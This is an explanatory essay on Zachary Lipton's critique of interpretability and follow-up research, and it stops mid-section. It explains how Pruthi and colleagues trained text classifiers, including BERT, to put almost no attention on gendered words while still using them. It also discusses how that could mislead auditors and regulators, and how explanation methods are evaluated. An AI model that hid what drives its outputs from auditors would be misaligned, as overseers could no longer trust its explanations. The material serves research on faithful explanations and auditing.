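# Zachary Lipton's work on deceptive and unreliable explanations of neural networks

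## Lipton's 2016 critique of interpretability

Neural networks make predictions through long chains of arithmetic, and people can rarely tell from a network's parameters why it made a particular prediction. Researchers have built methods to explain predictions, for instance by highlighting the words or pixels that mattered or by generating a sentence of justification, but these explanations may not describe what the network did. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, has made this point since 2015, first in essays and later in experiments with Danish Pruthi and other co-authors.

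Lipton is the Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Machine Learning at Carnegie Mellon University, where he directs a lab that works on machine-learning methods and their uses in medicine and language, according to the university's *Zachary Lipton* page. He was also chief technology officer of Abridge, whose software turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Healthcare Dive reported in May 2026, when Abridge named his successor, that he had moved to an advisory role there after receiving tenure.

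### Classifiers, attributions and two ways to judge them

Much of the work that followed Lipton's critique concerns text classifiers. A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or surgeon or physician for a short biography. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers train it on correctly labeled examples, then measure its accuracy on examples that were not used in training.

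Attributions are a common way to explain a classifier's output. They score or highlight the input tokens said to have driven the prediction. Attributions are often post-hoc explanations, which are given after the prediction and need not describe how the model computed it.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Suppose a classifier is given "She treats patients" and predicts "physician" rather than "surgeon" because of the word "She", since few surgeons in its training data were women. An explanation that highlights "treats patients" would satisfy most readers even though it is false. Some readers would mistake the faithful explanation, which highlights "She", for a fault in the highlighting. Plausibility is also much easier to check. A researcher can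 show people explanations and ask what they think, whereas testing faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of what the model relied on, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide.

### Attention as a weighted sum

Some networks seem to produce attributions without extra work, because they contain a component called attention. Researchers introduced attention in machine translation to align the words of a sentence with the words of its translation. It does less in a simple classifier, where it combines the network's vectors, one per token, into the single vector the network bases its answer on.

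The calculation has three steps. The network compares each token's vector with another vector, the query, and gets a score. It then converts the scores into attention weights, shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Finally it multiplies each token's vector by that token's weight and adds up the results. Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of an open textbook that Lipton co-wrote, works through a case with three abstract items. Here are its numbers, with the three words of the example above standing in for the items:

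| Token | Score | Attention weight | Vector | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0.67 | (1, 3) | (0.67, 2.01) |
| treats | −1 | 0.24 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| patients | −2 | 0.09 | (4, 1) | (0.36, 0.09) |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | (1.03, 2.10) |

The classifier's last layer turns the pair (1.03, 2.10) into a probability for each label. Larger gaps between scores make the weights more uneven. If all three scores are multiplied by ten, "She" takes 99.995 percent of the weight.

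Such weights are easy to read as an explanation because they are positive, they add up to 1, and there is one for every word. A weight of 0.67 on "She" seems to mean that the model spent two-thirds of its effort on that word. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) describe how common this reading had become. People spoke of the tokens a model "focuses on", and a survey of attention methods described plotting the weights as common practice. One team auditing occupation classifiers for gender bias looked at the weights on words like "she" and "he" because they took attention to show which tokens are most predictive.

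The arithmetic already gives some reason for doubt. In the table, "treats" gets about a quarter of the weight (0.24) and contributes a vector of zeros. It still affects the result, because its share dilutes the other two words and pulls the sum towards zero, but nobody could guess that effect from the weight alone. Dive into Deep Learning makes the general point that weights show how much a layer draws on each position, not what information it passes on, and that finding out how a part of the network affects the output takes an experiment that intervenes on that part. Pruthi and colleagues say practitioners often overlook a further complication, which is that in most networks earlier layers have already mixed each token's vector with information from its neighbours. By the time attention operates, the vector in the position of "patients" may well contain the information that the sentence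 is about a woman, so a small weight on "She" would not show that the model ignored gender.

### What people want when they ask for interpretability

Lipton's main statement of his general critique is *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which began as a paper for a 2016 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The magazine ACM Queue published a revised version in 2018. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its evidence comes from Lipton's reading of other people's papers and from real and hypothetical cases.

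Lipton argued that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He considered the charitable explanation that everyone agreed on a definition but nobody had written it down. He rejected it because he found the motives and methods in the literature too varied to share one definition. He concluded that claims of interpretability had what he called a "quasi-scientific character".

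Lipton starts with how researchers evaluate a model. The usual measures need only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so a person who has seen a good score and still asks for an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. For example, a classifier trained on pictures in which every orange object is a basketball can learn to label all orange objects as basketballs, and it will still do well on similar pictures. An employer may also want a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal. If anyone knew how to write ethics as a mathematical function, developers could put it into the training objective and treat the problem as solved. People ask to look inside the model because nobody knows how to do this.

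Lipton counted five aims that people have in seeking interpretability. Trust is the one they cite most loosely. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, showing that it is accurate should be enough, and interpretability serves no purpose. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with the model or being willing to hand over control to it. When handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it errs only where people also err, we would not expect letting it decide to make results worse.

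Others want to learn about causes. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, finds associations, so an interpretation can at best suggest a causal hypothesis for scientists to test. The third aim, transferability, concerns whether a model will still work when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withdraw the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

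Informativeness is a more modest aim. A diagnostic tool that shows a doctor similar past cases can be useful even if it doesn't show how it works. The fifth aim is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts were already using predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release, and high accuracy does little to show that such predictions don't discriminate by race. Someone denied a loan may also want a reason so they can contest the decision.

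These aims call for different evidence. For example, similar past cases might help the doctor a good deal without helping a defendant who suspects discrimination. So nobody can check a researcher's claim that a model is interpretable unless the researcher names the aim.

### Transparency, and whether linear models have it

Lipton divided the proposed remedies into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, an attempt to get other useful information from it. He then split transparency by the level at which someone might understand the model.

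Simulatability applies to the model as a whole and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but human mental capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. What counts as a small model can also vary, because a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, may be enormous even if the path for any single case is short.

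Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree corresponds to patients whose blood pressure exceeds a given value. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether someone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Lipton noted that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

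Lipton used these definitions to challenge the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, so it seems that anyone could see what matters by reading the weights. Lipton had first attempted this argument in a 2015 KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, using the example of a model that predicts diabetes. He allowed that a short verbal summary of the largest contributions might give a fair picture of a model with a handful of features, but it would not if the evidence were spread thinly across a million features.

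The weights can mislead in other ways too. Sugar intake, which one would expect to raise the risk of diabetes, can even get a negative weight in a diabetes model if the data also include blood glucose, because glucose is a much better predictor and training shifts weight onto it. A feature with a large weight may take the same value for 95 percent of patients, in which case it does little to explain why the model treats most of them differently. *Mythos* adds the example of flu vaccination, whose weight in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

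To compete with deep networks, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs, and a weight on an input that nobody can describe explains little. Deep networks tend to use raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs are at least meaningful. Lipton concluded that linear models lose simulatability when they have very many features and decomposability when their features are heavily engineered. A compact neural network could be more transparent, in the sense of simulatability, than a very large linear model.

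Lipton conceded that linear models keep their advantage in algorithmic transparency. He also granted that they have the better record in studying the natural world, though he knew of no theoretical reason why their record had to be better. His argument doesn't affect small linear models with familiar features. It weakens the claim that large linear models are interpretable, but it doesn't make large neural networks any easier to follow, which is one reason so much effort has gone into explaining networks from the outside.

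### Explanations after the fact

Post-hoc explanation is attractive because developers can keep their most accurate model and explain it afterwards. If humans are interpretable, it is also in this post-hoc sense. Lipton pointed out that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

Lipton's survey of interpretability methods shows how explanations can misrepresent the way a model makes decisions. Samantha Krening and colleagues built a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model describes the strategy in words. They trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. This training doesn't reward accuracy about how the first model chooses actions, so the explanations may be unfaithful however plausible they sound. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output, are at least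 based on the model's own calculations. But each map describes only one input, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Lipton warned that these maps may mislead people about what a model is "focusing on."

Lipton was more explicit in the 2018 version, where he wrote in a passage on verbal explanations that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred, which measures plausibility. He later told *Fortune* that "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense", a remark that Carnegie Mellon University reproduces. The magazine also reported that radiologists had come to him for help with hospital systems whose explanations of medical images made no sense to them.

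Two passages in the discussion at the end of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* matter most for what came later. In one, Lipton argues that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should specify what they mean by the term. They can show transparency directly, but for post-hoc explanation they should state a clear objective and give evidence that the method achieves it. Lipton did not say what the objective should be or how to measure success, so it is easier to agree with this demand than to meet it. He and his co-authors eventually proposed one answer, scoring explanations by how much they help a student model predict a teacher model's outputs.

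In the other passage, Lipton warns that developers who tune post-hoc methods to please their audience may end up, deliberately or not, optimising for "misleading but plausible explanations". No one has to intend a deception. If people reward explanations for sounding right, a method can score better while its explanations drift away from what the model does. Lipton compared this to hiring and college admissions, where he wrote that journalists and social scientists had shown that decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise discrimination by race or gender. In 2016 he could not point to a machine-learning system known to do the same. Pruthi and colleagues, Lipton among them, later built one by training classifiers to put almost no attention on gendered words while still using those words.

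## Training models whose attention misleads, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 three pairs of researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a classifier's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, replaced the attention weights in trained classifiers and changed nothing else. In one hostile film review they could move the weight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, meaning negative. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the weights to zero, highest first, until the classifier changed its decision. They often had to remove a large share of the weights, and could often remove fewer by starting with those that most affected the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen weights separately for each text, and that no trained model had produced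 them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second model to match the first model's outputs with different attention, and succeeded on four datasets. But the new weights mostly worked poorly when used in a simpler classifier, and Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can be one valid explanation even if others exist.

Lipton had commented on a draft of Jain and Wallace's paper. In practice, nobody would see the substitute weights in that paper, because the model doesn't compute them. Lipton then worked with Pruthi and others to train the model itself to have misleading attention, so an auditor who asked for its weights would get the misleading ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter were also training models at the time, but they pushed attention away from its original values in any direction, while Pruthi and colleagues picked particular words to hide. Lipton had warned in 2016 that developers might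 produce misleading explanations unintentionally, and in this experiment he and his co-authors did it on purpose to see how hard it was.

### The penalty

Training adjusts a model to minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model gives wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for attention to words they called impermissible, such as "she" or "Mr.":

penalty = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

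Here α is the list of attention weights for one text, and m is a list of the same length with a 1 for each impermissible token and a 0 for every other token. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and summing the results gives αᵀm, the total weight on the impermissible tokens. The other tokens receive the remaining weight, 1 − αᵀm. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the penalty positive. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to wrong labels. The researchers tried 0.1 and 1, and compared both with ordinary training, where λ is 0.

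If the gender words in a biography hold 0.514 of the attention, the penalty at λ = 1 is −log(0.486), or about 0.72. If training reduces their share to 0.013, the penalty falls to −log(0.987), or about 0.013. At a share of 0.99 the penalty would be about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 1.

This formula doesn't stop the model from using the words. The original loss is still lower when the predicted labels are correct, so if gender helps to predict them, training can lower both terms at once by getting the information to the last layer in some other way.

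Larger models have many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. The researchers wrote two versions of the penalty for these models. One averages the penalty over the heads. The other applies it only to the head that gives the impermissible tokens the most weight, because an auditor might inspect the heads one by one.

### Physicians and surgeons

In the main experiment, a classifier distinguished surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, which De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected for their audit of gender bias. More than 80 percent of the surgeons were men. Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the link between gender and occupation by keeping only about a tenth of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, then trained on 17,629 biographies and tested on 5,037. Gender words made up 6.5 percent of the tokens.

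They used three kinds of model. The embedding model is the simplest and applies attention directly to one vector per word, without first mixing information between words. The BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and passes information from word to word before applying attention. BERT is a much larger pretrained network with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The table gives accuracy and attention mass, which is the total attention weight on the impermissible tokens, averaged over the test texts. For BERT, it gives the mass in the head that attends to those tokens most.

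| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention mass | Penalty, λ = 1: accuracy | Penalty, λ = 1: attention mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| BERT (maximum) | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |

With the penalty, the embedding model's attention to gender words almost disappears, and its accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point. The first column gives evidence that the model still uses those words. When the researchers made the biographies gender-neutral, the same kind of model reached only 93.8 percent accuracy, about 120 fewer correct answers on the test set than the penalised model.

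Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the experiment with five random starting points. The embedding model's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 96.1 percent and its attention mass from 56.4 to 1.5 percent. They noted that gendered names such as "Mark" were not on the impermissible list, so a penalised model might use those instead. That probably doesn't explain the result, since their neutral texts replaced only the pronouns, and any names left in them did not close the gap.

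Still, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of what a model relies on, and the second task provides clearer evidence. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as female or male solely by their pronouns, so a model that uses the pronouns can classify every biography correctly. The embedding model was 66.8 percent accurate without pronouns. With pronouns and the full penalty, it was 99.2 percent accurate while giving the pronouns 0.8 percent of its attention.

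In the third task, the models predicted from reference letters whether a graduate programme had accepted the applicant, and the impermissible tokens were the ranks and percentiles at the end of each letter. The results are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. Under the full penalty, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 77.5 to 74.2 percent, slightly below the 74.7 percent it reached without the ranks, so there is no sign that this model still used the impermissible tokens.

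They do acknowledge one failure, in the fourth task, sentiment analysis. They attached a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and made the whole review impermissible, so only the irrelevant sentence could receive attention without penalty. Under the full penalty, the embedding model's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 48.4 percent, no better than guessing, and the BiLSTM's fell from 76.9 to 61.0 percent. BERT's stayed at about 90 percent.

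They suspected that the two smaller models had too few parameters. Habacker and colleagues tested this by making the word vectors two and four times as long, but accuracy fell just the same. Their own guess is that the penalty covered every word that carried any sentiment, whereas the other tasks left the models some useful words to attend to. Hiding a few telling words in a longer text seems much easier than hiding everything that matters, and it is what someone trying to conceal discrimination would want to do.

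Pruthi and colleagues also tested models that turn one sequence into another, where people read attention as showing which input word each output word comes from. Three of their four tasks were artificial, such as reversing a string of tokens, and the fourth was translating English image captions into German. They penalised attention to the matching input words. In translation, the lighter penalty cut attention to those words from 20.6 to 7.0 percent, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 23.7. The full penalty lowered BLEU by nearly four points.

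All these results concern accuracy, and two models can be equally accurate but make different predictions. The ordinary embedding model gets 3.7 percent of the physician and surgeon biographies wrong and the penalised one 3.8 percent. If they erred on entirely different people, they would disagree about 7.5 percent of the test set. Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed this by including the difference between their two models' outputs in the loss. Pruthi and colleagues did not, so their experiment does not show that the same decision can come with two different attention maps. I don't expect this to matter much for an audit, because a classifier that uses gender and hides it is a problem whether or not it always agrees with another classifier.

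### How the information gets past the weights

The recurrent model can easily get around the penalty because, by the time attention operates, the vector for "practices" can already record that the sentence began with "Ms." To measure this, Pruthi and colleagues took the BiLSTM they had trained with the penalty on the pronoun task and set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero. It still labelled over 99 percent of the biographies correctly. The embedding model, which can't move information between words, fell to about 50 percent in the same test.

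Serrano and Smith had seen signs of this spreading in models not trained to mislead. They had to remove far more attention weights to change a recurrent classifier's decision than to change the decision of a classifier that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, or with no other words.

The embedding model can use impermissible words only through the small attention weights they have left, so it makes their vectors longer. A vector of (1, 3) with a weight of 0.67 contributes as much to the sum as a vector of (67, 201) with a weight of 0.01. The researchers found that the vectors for impermissible words grew considerably during training in the embedding model but not in the BiLSTM, which didn't need longer vectors. Jain and Wallace had found that attention agreed much more closely with other measures of a word's importance in simple models without recurrent layers. Evidently, attention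 in these models can still mislead when someone trains them to hide their use of a word.

BERT is harder to interpret. The researchers blocked the flow of information between impermissible words and the rest of the text, which closes the route available to the BiLSTM. But BERT classifies a text using the vector of a marker at the start of the text, and they let that marker attend to every word in every layer. They told Habacker and colleagues that the penalty covered only the last of the 12 layers. The marker could therefore have picked up the gender words in the first 11, and an auditor who looked at attention in those layers might have noticed.

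### Three readers and 150 highlighted biographies

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether the attention weights would fool people by showing three graduate students biographies with the BiLSTM's predictions, highlighting words according to their weights. The students, who did not know about the research, saw 50 examples for each of three attention schemes: ordinary training, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training, and the new penalty. For each example, they said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the model's predictions.

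| Attention scheme | "Influenced by gender" | Trust, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96 percent accurate and used gender. Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the use of gender, but it tended to put all the attention on a single uninformative word, and the students didn't believe it. The new penalty left attention on words like "medicine", which look like sensible reasons.

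Only three students took part, and each gave one trust rating per scheme, so the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 amounts to a single point in one person's rating. Habacker and colleagues left the human study out of their replication because they thought a sample of this size added nothing. The fall from 66 percent to zero is too large for one odd answer to explain, but it is unsurprising, because the researchers had told the students that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the prediction, and the students had little other information to judge by.

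There is better evidence that false highlighting in general can mislead people. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered the output of Grad-CAM, another highlighting method, and found that the altered explanations could fool participants in a 200-person experiment. They also trained detectors that caught even minor alterations more than 80 percent of the time, given enough knowledge of the subject matter.

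### Whether the result applies to ordinary models

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, rejected this kind of experiment as a test of faithfulness. They argued that researchers who change the training objective are no longer studying the standard model, so the result can't show that attention is unfaithful in a model trained in the usual way.

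They also thought it contradicted Wiegreffe and Pinter, whom they read as showing that attention cannot change much without hurting performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter had claimed less than that. Their adversarial models kept their scores on all four datasets, and they granted that attention is easy to manipulate, though less easy than Jain and Wallace's experiment had suggested. How easy it is may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's procedure failed to produce different attention in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

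Madsen and colleagues also had evidence about ordinary training. They masked the 10% of words with the most attention, retrained the model, recomputed its attention and repeated. If attention is faithful, performance should fall faster than when they mask words at random. In BiLSTM models it fell faster on all eight datasets, though only slightly on one. Attention was among the best of the four methods they compared on every dataset except one of film-review sentences. It also ranked high when Pruthi, Lipton and others later scored explanations by how much they help a student model.

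So the objection holds against anyone who cites "Learning to Deceive" as proof that attention is generally unfaithful. Pruthi and colleagues themselves call it an open and ill-defined question whether ordinary attention weights give any insight. They claim that any such insight depends on knowing the model's training objective. Researchers who train their own models know the objective, but a regulator may not, because the company under audit chooses it and can add a penalty without saying so. Doing this would not take much skill, since Pruthi's team told Habacker and colleagues that they had got their results with conventional settings and no tuning.

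The objection is weak against this narrower claim, and Madsen and colleagues' own test would not help the regulator because it retrains the model at every step. They acknowledge that it therefore evaluates a type of model rather than the particular model a company uses.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes a change to the training objective that makes alternative attention weights harder to find. This can help regulators, but only if the developer wants to be honest or someone can check how the model was trained.

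An auditor with access to the model can use methods other than attention. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued that developers who want to know which words mattered have no good reason to use attention, because other methods follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output. One of these erases a word from the input and records how the output changes. Erasing "Ms." before the BiLSTM reads the text also keeps it out of the neighbouring words' vectors, unlike setting its attention weight to zero. However, a text with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The auditor would also need to run the test personally, since a company that can falsify attention weights could also falsify the results.

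## Scoring explanations by what a student learns, 2020 to 2022

An auditor who gives up on attention still has to choose among other attribution methods, which rarely agree. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020), which Lipton co-wrote, compared seven methods on a classifier of film reviews. For five of them, it measured the overlap between the 10 percent of tokens that each method scored highest. Two random selections of that size would share about 10 percent of their tokens. The selection made by LIME, one of the best-known methods, shared 11 to 16 percent with each of the other four, and the closest pair shared only 30 percent.

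The methods differ in what they calculate. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. Gradient norm measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's vector, and gradient × input multiplies that gradient by the vector. Integrated gradients adds up gradients at points along a line from a neutral reference input to the real one. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, while layer conductance scores the neurons of one layer and traces the scores back to the tokens. The seventh method is attention. If each method's top tokens are supposed to be the words that drove the prediction, either most of the lists are wrong or "drove" means something different for each method.

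Researchers had often supported a new method by looking at a few highlighted examples, which at best tests whether its explanations are plausible. Lipton had asked researchers in 2016 to state an objective and give evidence that they met it. In the 2020 paper, the objective is for explanations to help someone predict what the model will do.

### Learning from an admissions committee

The paper illustrates the test with graduate admissions. A committee, the teacher, accepts or rejects applicants by a rule it doesn't publish. A student who wants to know the rule studies past applications and their outcomes, then predicts the committee's decisions on new ones. A second student does the same, but also gets the committee's explanation for each past decision. Neither student gets explanations for the new applications. If the second student predicts better, the explanations conveyed something about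 the rule. An explanation such as "We received far too many applications" would not help.

The score is simulation accuracy, the share of unseen inputs on which student and teacher give the same output:

A(student, teacher) = average over unseen x of 1{student(x) = teacher(x)}

The term in braces is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ. The value of a set of explanations is the simulation accuracy of a student trained with them minus that of a student trained without them. Students train on the teacher's outputs rather than the correct labels, so copying one of the teacher's mistakes counts as a success.

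The word "simulate" has a different meaning here than in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where a model was simulatable if a person could step through its calculations in reasonable time. Pruthi and colleagues cite that paper as a source for their approach, but they only ask the student to predict outputs. This is closer to "forward simulation", a task that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, in which people predict a model's output from the input and an explanation. The newer test measures how useful a model's explanations are, rather than how transparent the model is. Researchers can apply it to networks far too big for anyone to step through, but a high score doesn't make those networks transparent, because one large network can score well at simulating another when nobody understands either.

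### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

The students get no explanations at test time because an explanation can reveal the classifier's output. Suppose a method highlights the first 10 percent of a review's tokens whenever the classifier predicts "positive" and the next 10 percent whenever it predicts "negative". These highlights do not show what the classifier relied on, but a student who saw them could predict every output from their position alone. Pruthi and colleagues call this a trivial explanation. It is an extreme case of label leakage and would get a perfect score in some earlier tests.

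A student trained on 1,000 reviews with trivial explanations had a simulation accuracy of 82.8 percent after the explanations were taken away, while a student trained without explanations reached 91.5 percent. The trivial highlights had taught the first student to attend to the opening of each review, which lowered its accuracy once they were gone.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a different remedy, which lets the student see explanations at test time and adjusts for leakage afterwards. They call an explanation leaking if a model can predict the output from the explanation alone. They measure how much explanations improve predictions in the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, then average the two figures, regardless of how many explanations each group contains. If the improvement is 10 points among leaking explanations and 2 points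 among the rest, the score is 6. They didn't treat leakage as a fault in itself. By their estimate, explanations written by people leak about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another.

Pruthi and colleagues objected that the adjusted score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can still be high if all but one leak trivially. Withholding explanations avoids both problems, but the student test then measures only what explanations teach about other cases, whereas someone refused a loan wants to understand that one refusal.

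Another way to cheat would be to list all the teacher's parameters in the explanation, which would let the student copy the teacher exactly. The researchers ruled this out by allowing only forms that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by using students built differently from the teacher. In 2020 they wrote that their approach "cannot be easily gamed", but they changed this to "less easily gamed" in the journal version (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022).

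### How a student model uses highlights

A student network needs a training procedure that uses the highlights in a review, whereas a person can draw conclusions just by reading them. Pruthi and colleagues tried two such procedures.

Attention regularisation adds a term to the student's loss that pulls its attention weights towards a target, which gives equal weight to every highlighted token and almost none to the others. The term is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another. If the explanation highlights four tokens, each has a target of 0.25. The divergence is about 0.92 if the student gives each of them 0.1, about 0.22 if it gives each 0.2, and essentially zero if it gives each 0.25.

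In multitask learning, the student also learns to predict the tokens that the explanation highlights. Both tasks share the same internal parameters, so what the student learns about the highlights can also help it predict the teacher's output. This procedure doesn't require the student to have an attention mechanism.

To check that students can learn from good explanations, the researchers first used people as teachers. In an existing dataset, annotators had labelled film reviews and marked the passages that supported their labels. A student trained on 600 reviews without the marks matched 75.5 percent of the labels on unseen reviews, and attention regularisation raised this to 81.5 percent. Multitask learning gave no benefit with fewer than 900 reviews, and added 1.4 points with 1,200.

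They then removed the marks at random, from none to all in steps of 10%. The student's accuracy fell as they removed more, with a correlation of −0.72. They admit that this is a simple notion of explanation quality. It is also a lenient one for their purpose, because missing marks are a milder fault than marks on the wrong words, which are what an auditor has to worry about.

### Which attributions helped

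In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT classifier that labelled 93.5 percent of film reviews correctly. Every method highlighted the 10 percent of tokens it ranked highest, so the student got the same number of highlighted tokens from each. The table shows simulation accuracy for a student of the same type and size as the teacher, and for a BiLSTM student without attention.

| Explanation | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 8,000 reviews |
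|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random tokens | 90.6% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Gradient norm | 91.6% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Gradient × input | 91.7% | 77.0% | 85.8% |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

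Attention explanations helped the BERT student most, followed by integrated gradients, while LIME did no better than no explanation. Attention still ranked first when the researchers highlighted 5, 20 or 40 percent of the tokens. Explanations also helped in question answering. With 250 examples, they raised a student's score for overlap with the teacher's answers from 25.0 to 32.9, but with 16,000 examples they gave almost no benefit.

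The researchers report that attention also does well under multitask learning, even for the BiLSTM student, which has no attention to regularise. They offer this in reply to the suspicion that attention scores best because the student learns through its own attention. At 4,000 reviews, the BiLSTM student gained 7 points from attention highlights.

But the same student gained 4.7 points from random highlights and 6.3 from trivial ones, so most of its improvement must come from having a second task, whatever the highlights contain. The trivial highlights may help because their position depends on the label, so predicting them is like practising the main task twice. According to the paper, trivial explanations do not outperform the control. This is true of every student trained by attention regularisation, but not of this one. At 8,000 reviews the evidence for attention is better, since attention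 beats random highlights by 1.9 points and every other method by at least 0.9.

The results for a BiLSTM student with attention are stronger evidence against this suspicion. Any favouritism towards attention should be greatest under attention regularisation, yet layer conductance beat attention there at both training sizes (81.7 against 81.1 percent with 1,000 reviews, and 85.5 against 84.6 with 2,000). Integrated gradients was slightly behind attention with 1,000 reviews, at 80.8 percent, and ahead of it with 2,000, at 85.5. Attention came first only under multitask learning, the reverse of what the suspicion predicts.

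Resemblance between student and teacher seems to matter more. When the student was BERT-base, like the teacher, attention led the next-best method by 1.3 to 1.6 points. The lead was 0.4 to 1.0 points with the larger version of BERT, and with BiLSTM students attention sometimes did worse than another method. Attention weights from one BERT may be especially easy for another BERT to use. The researchers measured how well the rankings of methods agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Across all pairs of students and training procedures, τ averaged 0.52, which means that about three-quarters of the pairs of methods came out in the same order. Changing only settings such as the learning rate hardly affected the ranking (τ = 0.95). The researchers recommend averaging over several kinds of student.

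A more serious difficulty is that the teacher was about 93.5 percent accurate, so anyone who judged the sentiment of every review correctly would agree with it that often while knowing nothing about how it works. The BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews with attention highlights agreed with the teacher 93.9 percent of the time. At that level, highlights could help by pointing out which words express sentiment, whether or not the teacher relied on them. With 8,000 reviews and multitask learning, the student given attention explanations reached 96.6 percent, so it must have reproduced nearly half of the teacher's mistakes. But a student without explanations reached 94.9 percent, and some of the shared mistakes may be on reviews that confuse any BERT model.

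In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, including Pruthi, repeated the test on the same reviews with a different pretrained network. With 2,000 reviews, students scored 84.8 percent without explanations, 90.1 percent with attention averaged over all layers and 84.2 percent with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients had come second in the earlier paper, so its ranking looks less secure than attention's. However, all the students in this experiment learned through attention.

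Fernandes and colleagues then trained the explanations themselves. Their method gives each of the teacher's 48 attention heads a weight and adjusts the weights so that the student imitates the teacher better, leaving the teacher unchanged. Simulation accuracy rose to 92.8 percent, and the highlights agreed better with those of human annotators than any of the untrained methods' did. They present this as a success, and it is one if the aim is to communicate with people. However, the closer agreement also supports the worry that this measure favors plausible highlights. They urge caution about judging explanations by this measure alone, especially where society might be affected.

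### Deleting the highlighted words

A rival approach tests the model directly. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human highlights, proposed two measures of faithfulness:

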